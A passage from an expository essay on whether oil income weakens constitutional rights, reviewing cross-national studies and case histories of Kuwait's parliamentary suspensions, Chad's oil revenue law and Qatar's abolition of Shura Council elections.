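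Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, looked at civil liberties more broadly. They used scores from Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries on freedom of speech and assembly, equal treatment under the law and similar rights. They followed 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008, separated the long-run effect of oil rents from yearly ups and downs, and found no robust long-run effect on civil liberties. They left out Norway, Britain and the United States, which were already full democracies at the start and had little room to change.

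The evidence is strongest for the rights that protect people from the state's courts, police and tax collectors. One reason may be that researchers can define a purge of judges more precisely than a free press. The broad scores combine many rights, and a government can restrict one while leaving others alone.

### Comparing practice with the text

Studies of torture or property measure only rights in practice. To learn whether written rights bind rulers, researchers need to measure constitutional compliance, which is how closely a government follows its own constitution.

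David Law, a law professor, and Mila Versteeg, Chilton's coauthor, built the first dataset of this kind in 2013. They recorded which of 15 rights appeared in 729 constitutions from 188 countries and compared the promises with ratings of what governments did. A country's score, from 0 to 1, is the protection its people get for the promised rights divided by the protection they would get if the government fully kept every promise. Rights that the constitution doesn't mention don't count.

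The newer Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 and 14 rules, including judicial independence, free media, the right to form parties and protection from torture. Its data on constitutional texts come from a project that codes the world's constitutions, and its data on government practice come from V-Dem. For each rule, a country gets 1 if the constitution promises it and the government keeps the promise, 0 if the government breaks the promise, and 0.5 if there is no promise. A statistical procedure then combines these values into an overall score.

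The middle value is meant to address the problem that a constitution promising little is easy to obey. Suppose five countries have different constitutions. The last column of the table is a simple average of the 14 rules, which is cruder than the database's own procedure but shows how the coding works.

| Rules promised | Promises kept | Share of promises kept | Average with 0.5 for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
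| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 0.50 |

The first country gets a perfect score on the share of promises kept, though its people have only two guarantees. The average ranks it below the country that keeps ten of fourteen promises, as most people would. But the average also ranks the country that promises two things and breaks both well above the one that promises fourteen and keeps three. A ruler who has been jailing editors could raise his score on press freedom from 0 to 0.5 by deleting that right from the constitution.

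Many constitutions also guarantee a right only within limits set by ordinary law, which lets a government narrow the right without violating the constitution. Anyone comparing oil states therefore has to look at how many rights each constitution promises and how it words them, as well as at the score.

V-Dem offers a simpler alternative. It asks experts to what extent members of the government respect the constitution, with five answers ranging from violating it at will to never violating it. The question has no fixed list of rights, but it is not quite clear what the experts have in mind when they answer. They have rated Bahrain even for years before 1971, when it was not independent and had no constitution of its own. They currently rate China above the United States on this question.

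The choice of measure matters most for the Middle East, the region with the best-known rentier states. V-Dem's experts rate it only slightly below the world average for respecting constitutions, but it ranks near the bottom in the 14-rule database. Some of this difference may arise because a monarch whose constitution gives him wide powers seldom needs to break it. The database's low score for the region cannot establish anything about oil's effect, because the regional average includes Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey as well as Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

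Researchers have used the 14-rule database to study the effects of coups, civil conflict, sanctions and populist governments. None appears to have tested it against oil income, although the data exist. The central claim, that written rights lose their force when rulers stop depending on their people, therefore appears never to have had a full statistical test.

Part of Cruz's dissertation compares oil reserves with V-Dem's question about respect for the constitution. In 1,695 observations of autocracies, governments violated their constitutions more when reserves were larger. Violations also rose during armed conflict and fell where elections were more competitive, which suggests that the measure reflects real violations. The oil effect is small. A tenfold increase in reserves is associated with less than a third of the increase in violations seen during armed conflict.

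Cruz's other results strengthen this finding. Autocracies with more oil also gave judges weaker formal protection and were less likely to let courts strike down unconstitutional policies. They purged judges more often and complied less with high court rulings they disagreed with. Oil-rich rulers broke their constitutions more often, even though a constitution that promises less should be easier to obey. Smith Bravo's judicial index also supports the finding, but it combines respect for the constitution with judicial independence and obedience to court orders.

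### Does oil cause the damage?

All these studies face endogeneity, meaning the supposed effect may influence the supposed cause. A government that nobody trusts may pump oil as fast as it can because it is unable to develop other industries. Oil dependence and bad courts would then occur together even if oil did no harm. A third factor, such as a long history of weak government, could also produce both.

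Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the best-known case for this view in 2011. Using data going back to 1800, they found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as their resource income grew. They concluded that earlier researchers had mistaken lasting differences between countries for an effect of oil.

Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that treating two centuries of data as a single period obscures a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the rent from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and took the rent. Ross argues that adding a single variable to mark the years after 1980 could overturn Haber and Menaldo's results. Between 1960 and 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times more likely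 to do so.

This timing matters for the cooperation share. The oil was in the ground before and after nationalization, so geology cannot explain the change, but rulers' income from it rose sharply. If the harm began when rulers got the money, a plausible reason is that they depended less on citizens. But in the same years the oil price jumped, and a wave of democratization began to spread through southern Europe, Latin America and later eastern Europe, where most countries had little oil.

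Blanco and colleagues repeated the test for the years after 1980 with different methods and concluded that Andersen and Ross's result was not robust. But their analysis of democracy scores left out nine countries whose scores had never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Libya. If oil helps keep regimes as they are, the analysis left out the countries where its effect was strongest. Ross reports a similar objection to Haber and Menaldo, whose analysis at one point excluded 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. The objection is weaker against Blanco and her coauthors' finding on civil liberties, because that analysis included the nine countries.

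The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Haber and Menaldo looked at changes in oil income. Ross accepts that a short boom has no consistent effect on democracy, but he thinks that high income over many years does, perhaps because rulers need time to build up savings and a system for distributing money. A constitution could similarly lose its force over twenty years of high oil income, even if it would survive a single year of it.

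Ross also argues that reverse causation should make oil look less harmful than it is. Companies avoid drilling where governments are unstable or likely to seize their equipment, so badly governed countries tend to find less oil. Rich democracies have about ten times more foreign investment in mining per square kilometer than developing countries. If oil had no political effect, badly governed countries should on average appear to have less oil than well-governed ones.

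A 2014 review by Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative effect of oil on democracy. Ross calls the effect "nontrivial", while Blanco and her coauthors describe it as small. They add that it was more strongly negative in the Middle East and North Africa and positive in Latin America. Combining studies averages out their random errors but does not remove a bias that most of them share.

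The evidence on oil's effect on the quality of institutions is more divided than the evidence on democracy. Ross cites two studies in which Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad find that oil's harm to most institutions disappears once they account for the higher incomes it brings. This net effect would matter to a citizen deciding where to live, but oil's direct effect is more relevant to the theory that rulers respect people they depend on, because higher incomes are a separate influence.

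The most convincing causal evidence comes from comparing towns within one country, since they share a constitution. In one Brazilian study that Ross describes, a 10 percent rise in federal transfers, which local people didn't provide, increased the corruption found in random audits by 10 to 12 percentage points. But a mayor cannot suspend the constitution or dismiss the supreme court, so the study shows how windfalls affect officials' honesty, not how they affect national constitutional rights.

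### The Gulf monarchies and the present balance

Smith and Waldner later reviewed the whole dispute in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* and were much less convinced than Ross. They say that very few studies deal credibly with endogeneity. They also find that since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, Middle Eastern producers have stayed autocratic, and producers in Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed records. In their view, any political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and oil may even have helped some new democracies elsewhere survive.

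Smith and Waldner also doubt that oil explains why the monarchies are autocratic, because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. The small Gulf states might not exist as separate countries without foreign powers' interest in them and their oil. Similar sheikhdoms without oil were mostly absorbed into larger states, so they do not appear in the data. Had they survived, they might have been just as autocratic. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they find no evidence of a resource curse.

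Their findings would leave an important part of the cooperation argument intact. In the earlier numerical example, a right held until the cooperation share fell below a third and then failed. If real rulers behave even roughly this way, moderate oil income should do little harm, and the damage should appear mainly in extreme rentier states, such as those of the Gulf. A curse limited to the Arabian Peninsula fits that prediction, but it would also be expected if the real cause were hereditary rule or British protection, which these states shared. A handful of neighboring monarchies is too small a sample to separate these explanations statistically.

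The dispute also affects how far Cruz's results can be trusted. Cruz treats proven reserves as "plausibly exogenous", meaning that politics does not influence them. Ross says reserves are poorly measured and often endogenous. Ross seems to be right, because a reserve is proven only after somebody has paid to look for it. But by Ross's argument, this bias would make Cruz's estimate too small.

Measurement is a more troublesome objection. With country fixed effects, Cruz's results depend on changes in each country's reserves, and some of those were mostly changes in reporting. In the 1980s several members of OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, sharply raised their reported reserves without announcing matching discoveries, while the cartel was setting production quotas. These revisions gave rulers no new income. Such errors usually make a real effect harder to detect, but they also make Cruz's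 exact figures unreliable. The versions based on the oil price and on the share of government revenue are less affected, and they agree with the main result.

Newer research has not resolved the matter. *Does dependence on natural resource rents reduce the quality of institutions*, a 2025 study of Africa, examines institutions in general rather than what constitutions promise. Overall, oil income has probably weakened courts and property rights in dictatorships since the 1970s, though by modest amounts on average. States with oil income probably also use more violence, but it is less clear that they do so because they depend less on their citizens. It remains unclear whether oil income weakens the press and parliaments. There is little sign of harm to courts in established democracies, but few of these countries have depended on oil for most of their revenue, and Masi and Ricciuti have had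 to study, one country at a time, democracies that found oil.

These averages may understate what happens to a right when the cooperation share is close to zero. They come mostly from countries whose oil income rose or fell by moderate amounts, and fixed-effects models give little weight to states that depended heavily on oil throughout the period. For those states, the record of what rulers did when a constitution obstructed them is more informative than another regression.

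## Kuwait's protected constitution and its three suspensions

Kuwait has the fullest record of this kind. It already depended on oil revenue when it adopted its constitution in 1962. The constitution gave an elected parliament, the National Assembly, enough power to cause real trouble for the emir, the hereditary ruler. It also contained clauses meant to stop anyone from setting it aside, but emirs suspended parts of it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Parliament returned in 1981 and 1992, but as of December 2026 it had not returned after the 2024 suspension.

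### Why the ruling family agreed to a constitution

Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, the emir who had paid the notable families generously for their land, needed support even though he did not need taxes. Kuwait became independent from Britain in June 1961, and Iraq claimed the whole country. According to Orient XXI's *Kuwait. Parliament's suspension jeopardizes an exception in the Gulf*, he hoped a constitution would make the emirate more legitimate and help it win diplomatic recognition. The constitution's drafters also saw an elected assembly as a way to widen support for the ruling Al Sabah family, according to the history on Country Studies, and they had a precedent in a short-lived assembly of 1938.

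Another explanation is the strength of Kuwait's merchants. The political scientist Jill Crystal compared Kuwait with Qatar and argued that Kuwait's merchants, who were stronger and more independent before oil, used that position to gain a place in politics. Sean Yom traces the bargain between merchants and ruler to the 1930s, when merchants challenged the ruler just as Britain partly withdrew its support. *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly* (Herb 2016) tests the idea by adding other Gulf ports to the comparison. A gazetteer from the 1900s records 65 steamer visits to Manama in Bahrain, 50 to Dubai and only 34 to Kuwait. Merchants in all three towns joined movements for a legislative assembly in the late 1930s, but only Kuwait ended up with a strong parliament.

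Herb concludes that the Iraqi threat was crucial. Steamer visits are a crude measure of political weight. He also allows that Kuwait's merchants, nearly all Arab and many from the town's founding families, may have had closer ties to the rest of society than merchants elsewhere, but he doubts that these ties are a sufficient explanation.

If Iraq was the main reason, the emir granted these rights because he needed loyalty at home and recognition abroad (F and X in the earlier inequality), and they never depended on revenue. If Crystal or Yom is right, the constitution partly reflects a bargain from when the ruler still needed merchants, and the oil years show how long such a bargain can last after that need ends.

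### What parliament could do

Under Kuwait's constitution, available in English in the Constitute Project's *Kuwait 1962 (reinst. 1992)*, voters elect fifty members of the National Assembly for four-year terms. No law can take effect without the Assembly's approval. The emir can send a bill back, but the Assembly can override him with a two-thirds vote, or with a simple majority if it waits for a later session. The Assembly debates the budget item by item, and only a law can grant a concession over a natural resource. A majority of the Assembly must approve the emir's choice of heir.

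The Assembly's most important power is over ministers. After questioning a minister in the chamber, ten members can call for a vote of confidence, and a majority of the elected members can remove him. The Assembly cannot vote out a prime minister directly, but it can declare that it is unable to work with him. The emir then has to dismiss him or call an election, and if the new Assembly repeats the declaration, the prime minister loses his post. Herb considers this the main reason that Kuwait's parliament was stronger than any other in the Gulf. By 2016 no minister had lost a vote of confidence, though several had resigned because they expected to lose one.

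Parliament sometimes protected people who had no leverage of their own. Orient XXI reports that parliament's vocal opposition was probably why the government dropped a plan to give its stateless residents, known as Bidoon, citizenship of the Comoros, a poor island state in the Indian Ocean. The United Arab Emirates went ahead with a similar scheme.

Kuwait was still not a democracy. The emir appoints the prime minister and cabinet without needing a majority in the Assembly, and ministers sit there and vote on everything except confidence motions. Women could not vote until 2005.

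### The clauses that protected it

Article 174 makes the constitution hard to amend. An amendment needs "the consent of two thirds of the members composing the Assembly" as well as the emir's approval, and the Assembly cannot override his refusal, though it can for an ordinary bill. With 50 elected members and 15 ministers from outside parliament, two thirds is 44 votes. An emir who wants an amendment therefore needs the votes of 29 elected members even if every minister supports him.

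Article 175 entrenches the monarchy and forbids any proposal to change the constitution's principles of liberty and equality, except for "an increase of the guarantees of liberty and equality". It covers less than it seems to. It does not mention the Assembly, so the emir and two thirds of the members could lawfully weaken parliament by amendment. Ordinary laws also set the limits of many rights, including press freedom.

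Article 181 bars suspension of any provision "save in the course of Martial Law". Even then, the Assembly continues to meet and its members keep their immunity from prosecution. The emir must submit martial law to the Assembly within fifteen days, or at its first meeting if it is in recess, and a majority must renew it every three months. An emir who follows these rules therefore cannot suspend the constitution without the Assembly's consent.

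All of this depends on the Assembly being able to meet. The emir may dissolve it, but to prevent abuse, Article 107 requires an election within two months. If he holds none, the old Assembly recovers its full powers and convenes as though he had never dissolved it. However, the Assembly has only its own guards to enforce this, while the emir commands the army and the police.

### The suspensions of 1976 and 1986

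On both occasions the emir dissolved parliament, let the two months pass without an election and suspended several articles of the constitution. Brown (2024), in *Kuwait in Suspended Animation*, finds that the 1976 order had almost the same wording as the one another emir issued in 2024. It referred to sound democratic governance, Islamic law and authentic Kuwaiti traditions.

The circumstances suggest a less noble motive. Both parliaments had repeatedly tried to get accurate information about the state's finances, particularly its oil business, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *With Parliamentary Suspension, Kuwait Has More to Gain Than Lose* (2024). Unlike England's Parliament after 1688, Kuwait's Assembly had no taxes it could withhold to force the government to disclose its accounts.

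The Constitutional Court never ruled on whether either suspension was lawful (Verfassungsblog, *The Emir Giveth, the Emir Taketh Away*, 2024), although most commentators consider both unconstitutional.

The ruling family tried to rewrite the constitution during each suspension and failed. Brown attributes the 1981 restoration to pressure from inside Kuwait. The timing suggests it may also have been a response to the 1979 revolution in Iran, which overthrew the shah, another ruler with oil, and neither explanation involves revenue.

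After 1986, organized opposition did not appear until 1989, when former members of parliament began a campaign of Monday meetings in diwaniyas, the reception rooms of private houses where Kuwaitis gather to talk. Kuwait had no legal political parties, so the diwaniyas served some of the functions that Chilton and Versteeg expect organizations to serve. The meetings were also difficult to suppress lawfully, because Article 44 lets people meet in private without permission and bars the security forces from private meetings.

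### Citizens, Americans and the return of parliament in 1992

The Monday meetings did not bring parliament back. In 1990 Emir Jaber instead offered a council with much weaker powers. Iraq invaded that August, and the ruling family fled. Later that year, in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, the family met leading Kuwaitis, who made the return of parliament one of their main demands. A US-led coalition freed Kuwait in 1991, and parliament returned in 1992 under the unamended constitution.

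The invasion forced the ruling family into exile, where it had to show that Kuwaitis wanted it back and needed foreign armies to recover the country. Because its dependence on both groups began with the same event, timing alone cannot show which dependence led to the restoration of parliament. Brown credits domestic pressure, with some help from American pressure.

Comparisons suggest that he is right to include both. Pressure from citizens was probably not enough, since it had produced only the weak council before the invasion. American protection was not enough either. Saudi Arabia relied on the same American army in 1990 and has never held national elections. Kuwaitis had already been demanding their parliament for a year when the invasion gave their demand more force. They also had a constitution to go back to, so nobody had to negotiate a new one.

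This leverage was real, but it came from a foreign invasion rather than from anyone's work or taxes. Citizens cannot bring about an invasion to gain leverage, and they would not want to.

### May 2024

Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad became emir in December 2023 and attacked the government and parliament in his first speech. In February a member criticized the speech, and the Speaker had the remark deleted from the record. When the Assembly voted to overrule the Speaker, the emir lawfully dissolved it under Article 107. In the April election, voters returned 39 of the 50 previous members. Thirty members then publicly opposed the return of the interior minister, and the prime minister reportedly could not find an elected member willing to join his cabinet, although the constitution requires at least one.

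On May 10, four days before the new parliament was due to open, Sheikh Mishal dissolved it and suspended all or part of seven constitutional articles for up to four years. He listed the articles in a televised order (transcript in Dailymotion, 2024).

| Article | What it provides | What suspending it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | The emir and the Assembly share the power to legislate | The emir and cabinet legislate alone |
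| 65 (part) | A bill becomes law if the emir does not return it in time | The emir can ignore a bill indefinitely |
| 71 (part) | Decrees issued without parliament lapse unless it later approves them | Decrees stay in force |
| 79 | Every law needs the Assembly's approval | No law needs it |
| 107 | An election follows a dissolution within two months | The emir chooses when to hold an election, if at all |
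| 174 | Amendments need two thirds of the Assembly | The emir can set another procedure |
| 181 | Nobody may suspend the constitution except under martial law | The emir can suspend the other six |

As Brown points out, the emir suspended Article 181, the article that forbade him to suspend the others. This makes no legal sense, because he had no power to suspend Article 181 if it bound him and no need to if it did not. Better drafting would not have prevented this, because he could also have suspended any further clause protecting Article 181.

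On Weingast's account, such a clause can still work as a signal to resist, and Kuwaitis could easily see that the emir had broken Article 181. Yet there was no mass protest, and even the newly elected members said little. Verfassungsblog mentions public disillusionment with democracy, the emir's background in the security services and the lack of a foreign threat that would have forced him to seek support.

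Fear probably played a part too. Within months, courts had sentenced two former members of parliament to three and four years in prison for infringing on the emir's authority, as the Gulf Centre for Human Rights reports in *Restore Parliament and stop prosecution of parliamentarians and political activists* (2024). One had made his remarks at a campaign event, and an appeal court later released him on bail. When a constitutional limit is clear, everyone can see that the ruler has crossed it, but they still have no assurance that others will act.

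### The case for the suspension

Arab News' *Kuwait's emir dissolves parliament, suspends some parts of constitution* quotes Sheikh Mishal as saying that he had "no option other than taking this hard decision to rescue the country". He accused members of parliament of interfering in his choice of ministers and heir, and accused earlier governments of breaking the law under parliamentary pressure.

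The emir had a good deal of evidence that the system was not working. Kuwait had gone through 46 cabinets and 21 elections in 62 years, and only one parliament since 2003 had served its full term. The Arab Reform Initiative's paper, which supports the suspension, cites the International Monetary Fund's complaint that the deadlock had held up important reforms. It also blames parliament for stalled privatization and for chasing short-term benefits for voters. Parliament also refused to let the government borrow abroad, which forced ministers to draw on savings meant for future generations. Brown opposes the suspension but agrees that too many people could block a decision.

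Sixty-six percent of Kuwaitis also said that parliament was obstructing the government, according to an Arab Barometer survey from just before the suspension. But the same percentage valued parliament's oversight of the government, and 57 percent favored new elections under a different electoral law.

The main reply is that the emir could lawfully have gone to the Constitutional Court or called another election. Verfassungsblog also blames the deadlock on the constitution's design, under which members of parliament have no say in choosing the cabinet and so use their power to question ministers instead. Ministers contributed to the deadlock by staying away from sessions they disliked, which often forced the Speaker to adjourn. Two of the corruption cases that the Arab Reform Initiative cites in the emir's favor involve a former defense minister and a former prime minister's son, and parliament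 was one of the few bodies that could question such people.

Brown adds that earlier suspensions produced neither a better constitution nor a more docile parliament. He expects a longer suspension to weaken the distinction between the ruling family's property and the public's.

The critics have the stronger legal argument, and the emir's supporters are right that the deadlock was damaging. But a guarantee offers little protection if the ruler can break it whenever he has a good reason, because rulers can usually find one.

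### Government by decree

The emir and cabinet now make the laws. In June 2024 he named a crown prince without the Assembly vote that Article 4 requires, although Article 4 was not on his list of suspended articles. The cabinet has also begun to change its own oversight. The constitution attaches the State Audit Bureau to parliament so that it can check public spending. On December 1, 2026, the cabinet approved a higher threshold for the bureau's oversight, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet reviews security threats, business reforms and major policy changes* (2026). The bureau will presumably review fewer transactions as a result.

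The courts remain open, but they have treated the constitutional suspension as settled. In June 2026 a committee of the Constitutional Court rejected an appeal from a parliamentary employee who had earned 4,944 dinars a month before a 2025 decree suspended the Assembly's internal rules and moved its staff to the ordinary civil service pay scale. He argued that the decree violated equality and the separation of powers, among other principles. The committee found no serious constitutional objection, as Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* (2026) reports. It cited the emir's order of May 2024 only as background to the decree. The case was about pay and did not settle whether the constitutional suspension was lawful, but it shows that judges still apply constitutional principles to pay disputes without addressing the larger breach.

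### Who counts as a Kuwaiti

The largest loss of rights since 2024 has come through the withdrawal of nationality, which required no constitutional amendment. Many of the constitution's guarantees, including protection from deportation, free schooling, a right to work and help in old age, apply only to citizens. Article 27 leaves nationality to ordinary law and lets the government withdraw it only "within the limits of the Law". That gave some protection while parliament wrote the laws, but the emir now sets those limits by decree.

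*Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026), a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, estimates that 70,000 people have lost their nationality since 2024, or between 250,000 and 300,000 including dependents. Stockwood calls the total including dependents almost a quarter of the Kuwaiti population, but Kuwait had about 1.5 million citizens in 2024, so it is closer to a sixth to a fifth. The centre is an advocacy group, and its *Kuwait* (2026) acknowledges that no official total exists. But Euronews' *الكويت تشدد قانون الجنسية* (2026) also puts the number in the tens of thousands, based on official data and media reports.

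The campaign to revoke citizenship has hit women who became Kuwaiti by marrying a Kuwaiti especially hard. Such a woman may learn from a list in the newspaper that she has lost her citizenship. She has no way to challenge the decision, and without a valid identity card she may lose access to her bank account, her job and medical care. Many articles of the constitution no longer apply to her, even though their text has not changed.

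The government says it is correcting fraud, and some of the fraud is real. The Arab Reform Initiative describes a Saudi who forged Kuwaiti nationality, worked in the justice ministry and took 315,000 dinars of public money. Governments in the 1970s and 1980s also handed out citizenship to gain political supporters. But a hearing before a judge would help separate forgers from everyone else. The decrees also allow the government to withdraw nationality for acts it considers harmful or a threat to security, and former members of parliament and activists are among those who have lost theirs. A decree of May 2026 extended the risk of losing nationality to Kuwaitis by origin, citizens whose families settled in the country before 1920.

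Decree-Law 79 of August 23, 2026 bars naturalized Kuwaitis from voting, standing for election or accepting appointment to any representative body, according to the full text in Al-Jarida's *صدور مرسوم بقانون بتعديل بعض أحكام المرسوم الأميري بقانون الجنسية الكويتية* (2026). They remain citizens but lose the political rights that parliament gave naturalized citizens in 1994. For many, the vote is the greater loss, because the constitution already required members of parliament to be "originally" Kuwaiti. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights reads the law as covering their descendants too, although the new paragraph in the nationality law does not mention them. The decree cites as its authority both the constitution and the order that suspended parts of it.

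A ruler who depends on taxes would lose revenue by cutting 70,000 people off from their jobs and bank accounts. Kuwait's treasury loses almost nothing, and it saves whatever it was spending on them. The remaining citizens may gain, since fewer people now share the oil income, which gives them the same reason as Weingast's Ben not to intervene. Measures of constitutional compliance may miss this loss of rights, because a government can keep every promise to its citizens while reducing the number of citizens.

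### Six decades with oil

The constitution nevertheless lasted much longer than the simplest version of the cooperation argument would predict. Between its adoption and May 2024, it was suspended for about eleven years and in full operation for roughly fifty. During those fifty years oil paid for nearly everything, yet members of parliament questioned ministers, forced some to resign and blocked laws the government wanted. Emirs usually held an election within two months of dissolving parliament, even when they could expect the opposition to win.

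Oil dependence cannot explain the timing of the suspensions, because it was high throughout. The ruling family's need for support, however, varied for reasons other than oil. The family conceded most in 1962 and 1992, after Iraq had threatened the country's existence. Oil income seems to have made suspension affordable, since no emir lost revenue by it, while politics determined when emirs tried it and how long it lasted.

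Kuwait is under threat again. Its cabinet met in December 2026 after Iranian attacks on the country, but parliament remains closed. Unlike the exiles of 1990, the emir still has his capital and his army, and he does not have to prove that his people want him back. His order gives him until May 2028 to put constitutional amendments to either a referendum or a new parliament. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) notes that Kuwait no longer has a clear mechanism for restoring the Assembly.

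## Amendment, permanent emergency and repeal in other resource states

Kuwait's emir openly broke his constitution because parliament could block any lawful change to it. Rulers of other resource states had easier options. Chad's parliament rewrote an inconvenient law, Qatar's emir amended his constitution, Brunei's sultans have used an emergency clause for more than sixty years, and Bahrain's ruler issued a new constitution.

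Rulers without oil do these things too. Comparing oil states with Tunisia and Jordan, two Arab states with little oil, helps show how much the oil mattered. Jordan is the weaker comparison, because foreign governments have often funded a large part of its budget, and such money is rent under Mahdavy's definition.

### Chad's oil revenue law

Chad passed a law on how to spend its oil money in January 1999, more than four years before it exported any. It was one of the poorest countries in the world and had a long history of coups and civil war. Its oil could reach the sea only through a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometers across Cameroon. *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters 2012) recounts that Exxon, which led the oil consortium, refused to go ahead without the World Bank. The companies wanted protection against expropriation, and they hoped the Bank's presence would deflect campaigners'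 criticism. According to *Betting on oil*, the Bank used its position as gatekeeper to write spending limits and outside oversight into Chadian law.

The law covered royalties and dividends. It put 10 percent into a Future Generations Fund, for Chadians who would live after the oil ran out. Of the rest, the government had to spend 80 percent of royalties and 85 percent of dividends on priority sectors such as health, education and rural development, and 5 percent of royalties in the oil-producing south. *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), a review by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, gives these percentages. The table applies them to $100 of each kind of income, after loan repayments.

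| Use | From $100 of royalties | From $100 of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Fund | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Priority sectors | $72.00 | $76.50 |
| Oil-producing region | $4.50 | $0 |
| Government's free choice | $13.50 | $13.50 |

Taxes on the oil companies fell outside the law, and they later became a substantial part of Chad's oil income.

The companies paid the royalties and dividends into a London account that the Bank could freeze. Spending from it needed approval from a committee called the Collège. Four of the committee's nine members came from civil society, one each from the unions, religious groups, human rights organizations and other associations.

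President Idriss Déby, who had seized power in 1990, began to weaken the Collège before any oil money arrived. He put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank and violated the constitution by choosing a new head of the supreme court. Both institutions had a seat on the Collège. It still published a critical report in 2004, describing overpriced goods and contracts awarded without competition, but it could not make the government act on the report.

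Oil began to flow in July 2003. By late 2005 soldiers were deserting to join rebels based in Sudan, and civil servants were on strike over unpaid salaries. The government asked the Bank to loosen the law, and the Bank told it to give the arrangement more time. On December 29 the government amended the law without the Bank's consent. The amendment abolished the Future Generations Fund, released the $36 million in it to cover the budget deficit, and added security, justice and territorial administration to the priority sectors.

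A week later the Bank froze the London account and suspended about $124 million in payments to Chad, a figure reported in the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). In April 2006, shortly after rebels attacked the capital, the oil minister threatened to stop the oil within three days unless the Bank lifted the freeze or the companies paid $125 million directly to the treasury. The Bank gave in before the end of the month.

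Under the settlement completed that July, the Bank accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund. Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its entire budget on priority sectors, which on paper was more than the old law required because it covered all revenue. In 2007 it spent about 58 percent, mainly because military spending had risen sharply. The Bank asked Chad in August 2008 to repay its loans early, and Chad paid the outstanding $65.7 million on September 5. Crisis Group's *Oil in Chad* (2010) describes the repayment as Chad's own offer. In both accounts, the Bank then gave up its role in managing the oil money.

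The Bank had leverage mainly because Chad could not build the pipeline without it. *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters 2007) explains the Bank's retreat with a theory first developed for multinational companies. An investor can set terms while the host country is waiting for the money. Once the investor has paid for a mine or a pipeline, it cannot move the asset elsewhere, and the host can demand better terms.

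The size of the oil income made this worse. Chad's government took in about $112 million in 2000, less than the $124 million that the Bank later suspended. In 2008 it took in over $2 billion, almost 90 percent of it from oil, and $124 million would have been about 6 percent of that. The freeze on the London account was potentially a more serious penalty, but it worked only if the companies kept paying into the account, and for a time they stopped at the government's request.

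Chad was also building ties with China. It restored diplomatic relations with Beijing in 2006, and a Chinese state company bought exploration rights in Chad the following January. Crisis Group thinks the Western-led consortium took the government's side because it feared losing future concessions to Chinese competitors. Gould and Winters add that the United States and France pressed the Bank to settle. American companies owned 65 percent of the oil project, and both governments wanted Déby's help with regional security.

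The government blames the war for what happened, and rebels did nearly overthrow Déby in 2006 and 2008. But Gould and Winters point out that much of his military spending had gone to his intelligence service and personal guard, which left ordinary soldiers unpaid. The evaluators conclude that no other design would have achieved the program's goals without the government's commitment. They also think that Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank, so the law had some effect even though it failed.

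Oil does not explain everything Déby did in those years. His 2005 referendum removed the limit on presidential terms, but Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, had done the same in 2002 with hardly any oil. The revenue law is better evidence, because Déby accepted it when his government was short of money and discarded it once oil revenue came in. However, his dependence on foreigners changed far more than his dependence on Chadians, who had little leverage over him in either period. In the earlier inequality, the main change was that X, the penalty from outsiders, had become small compared with what he could gain.

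A constitutional clause might have been harder to repeal than a statute, but there is little reason to think it would have worked much better. *Oil and Natural Gas* (Choudhry and Stacey 2014) examines the oil provisions in Arab constitutions, and its preface describes a consensus that these provisions have done very little to make the industry more transparent or to distribute its revenue fairly.

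### Qatar's vote to end elections

Qatar's constitution, which voters approved in 2003, promised a Shura Council with 30 elected members and 15 appointed by the emir. The Council approves the budget, passes bills and can remove a minister by a two-thirds vote. ABC News' *Qatar's ruler says his nation will vote on abandoning legislative elections* still describes it as an advisory body without influence over defense, security or the economy.

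Qatar did not hold the promised election until October 2021. The election law provoked protests by excluding naturalized citizens, meaning those whose families settled in Qatar after 1930. Many of them came from tribes with historical ties to Saudi Arabia. Of the 233 candidates, 101 withdrew on polling day, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Protect citizens political rights and restore election of Shura Council members*. None of the 28 women who ran won a seat.

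Three years later, on October 15, 2024, the emir, Sheikh Tamim, proposed to appoint the whole Council. Gulf News' *Qatar referendum to vote on scrapping Shura Council elections* quotes him as saying he had called the election because he "refused to let provisions in the constitution remain awaiting implementation". He now argued that competition between families and tribes could divide the country.

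The change took three weeks, according to International IDEA's *Stability or Elections*. A Council committee began reviewing the amendments the day after the emir's speech. On October 28 all 45 members approved them, including the 30 elected members. In the referendum on November 5, turnout was 84 percent and 90.6 percent of valid votes were in favor. Gulf Times' *Amir opens new Shura Council session Tuesday* reports that the emir appointed a new Council of 49 members in October 2025.

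The large majority is hard to interpret. International IDEA attributes it to trust in the leadership and anxiety about a volatile region. The referendum came only six days after the decree that set its date, and voters had to accept or reject 19 amendments. One of these let naturalized citizens become ministers and Council members, which they had wanted. The emir could have made citizens equal by letting naturalized citizens vote too, but he took the vote away from everyone else instead.

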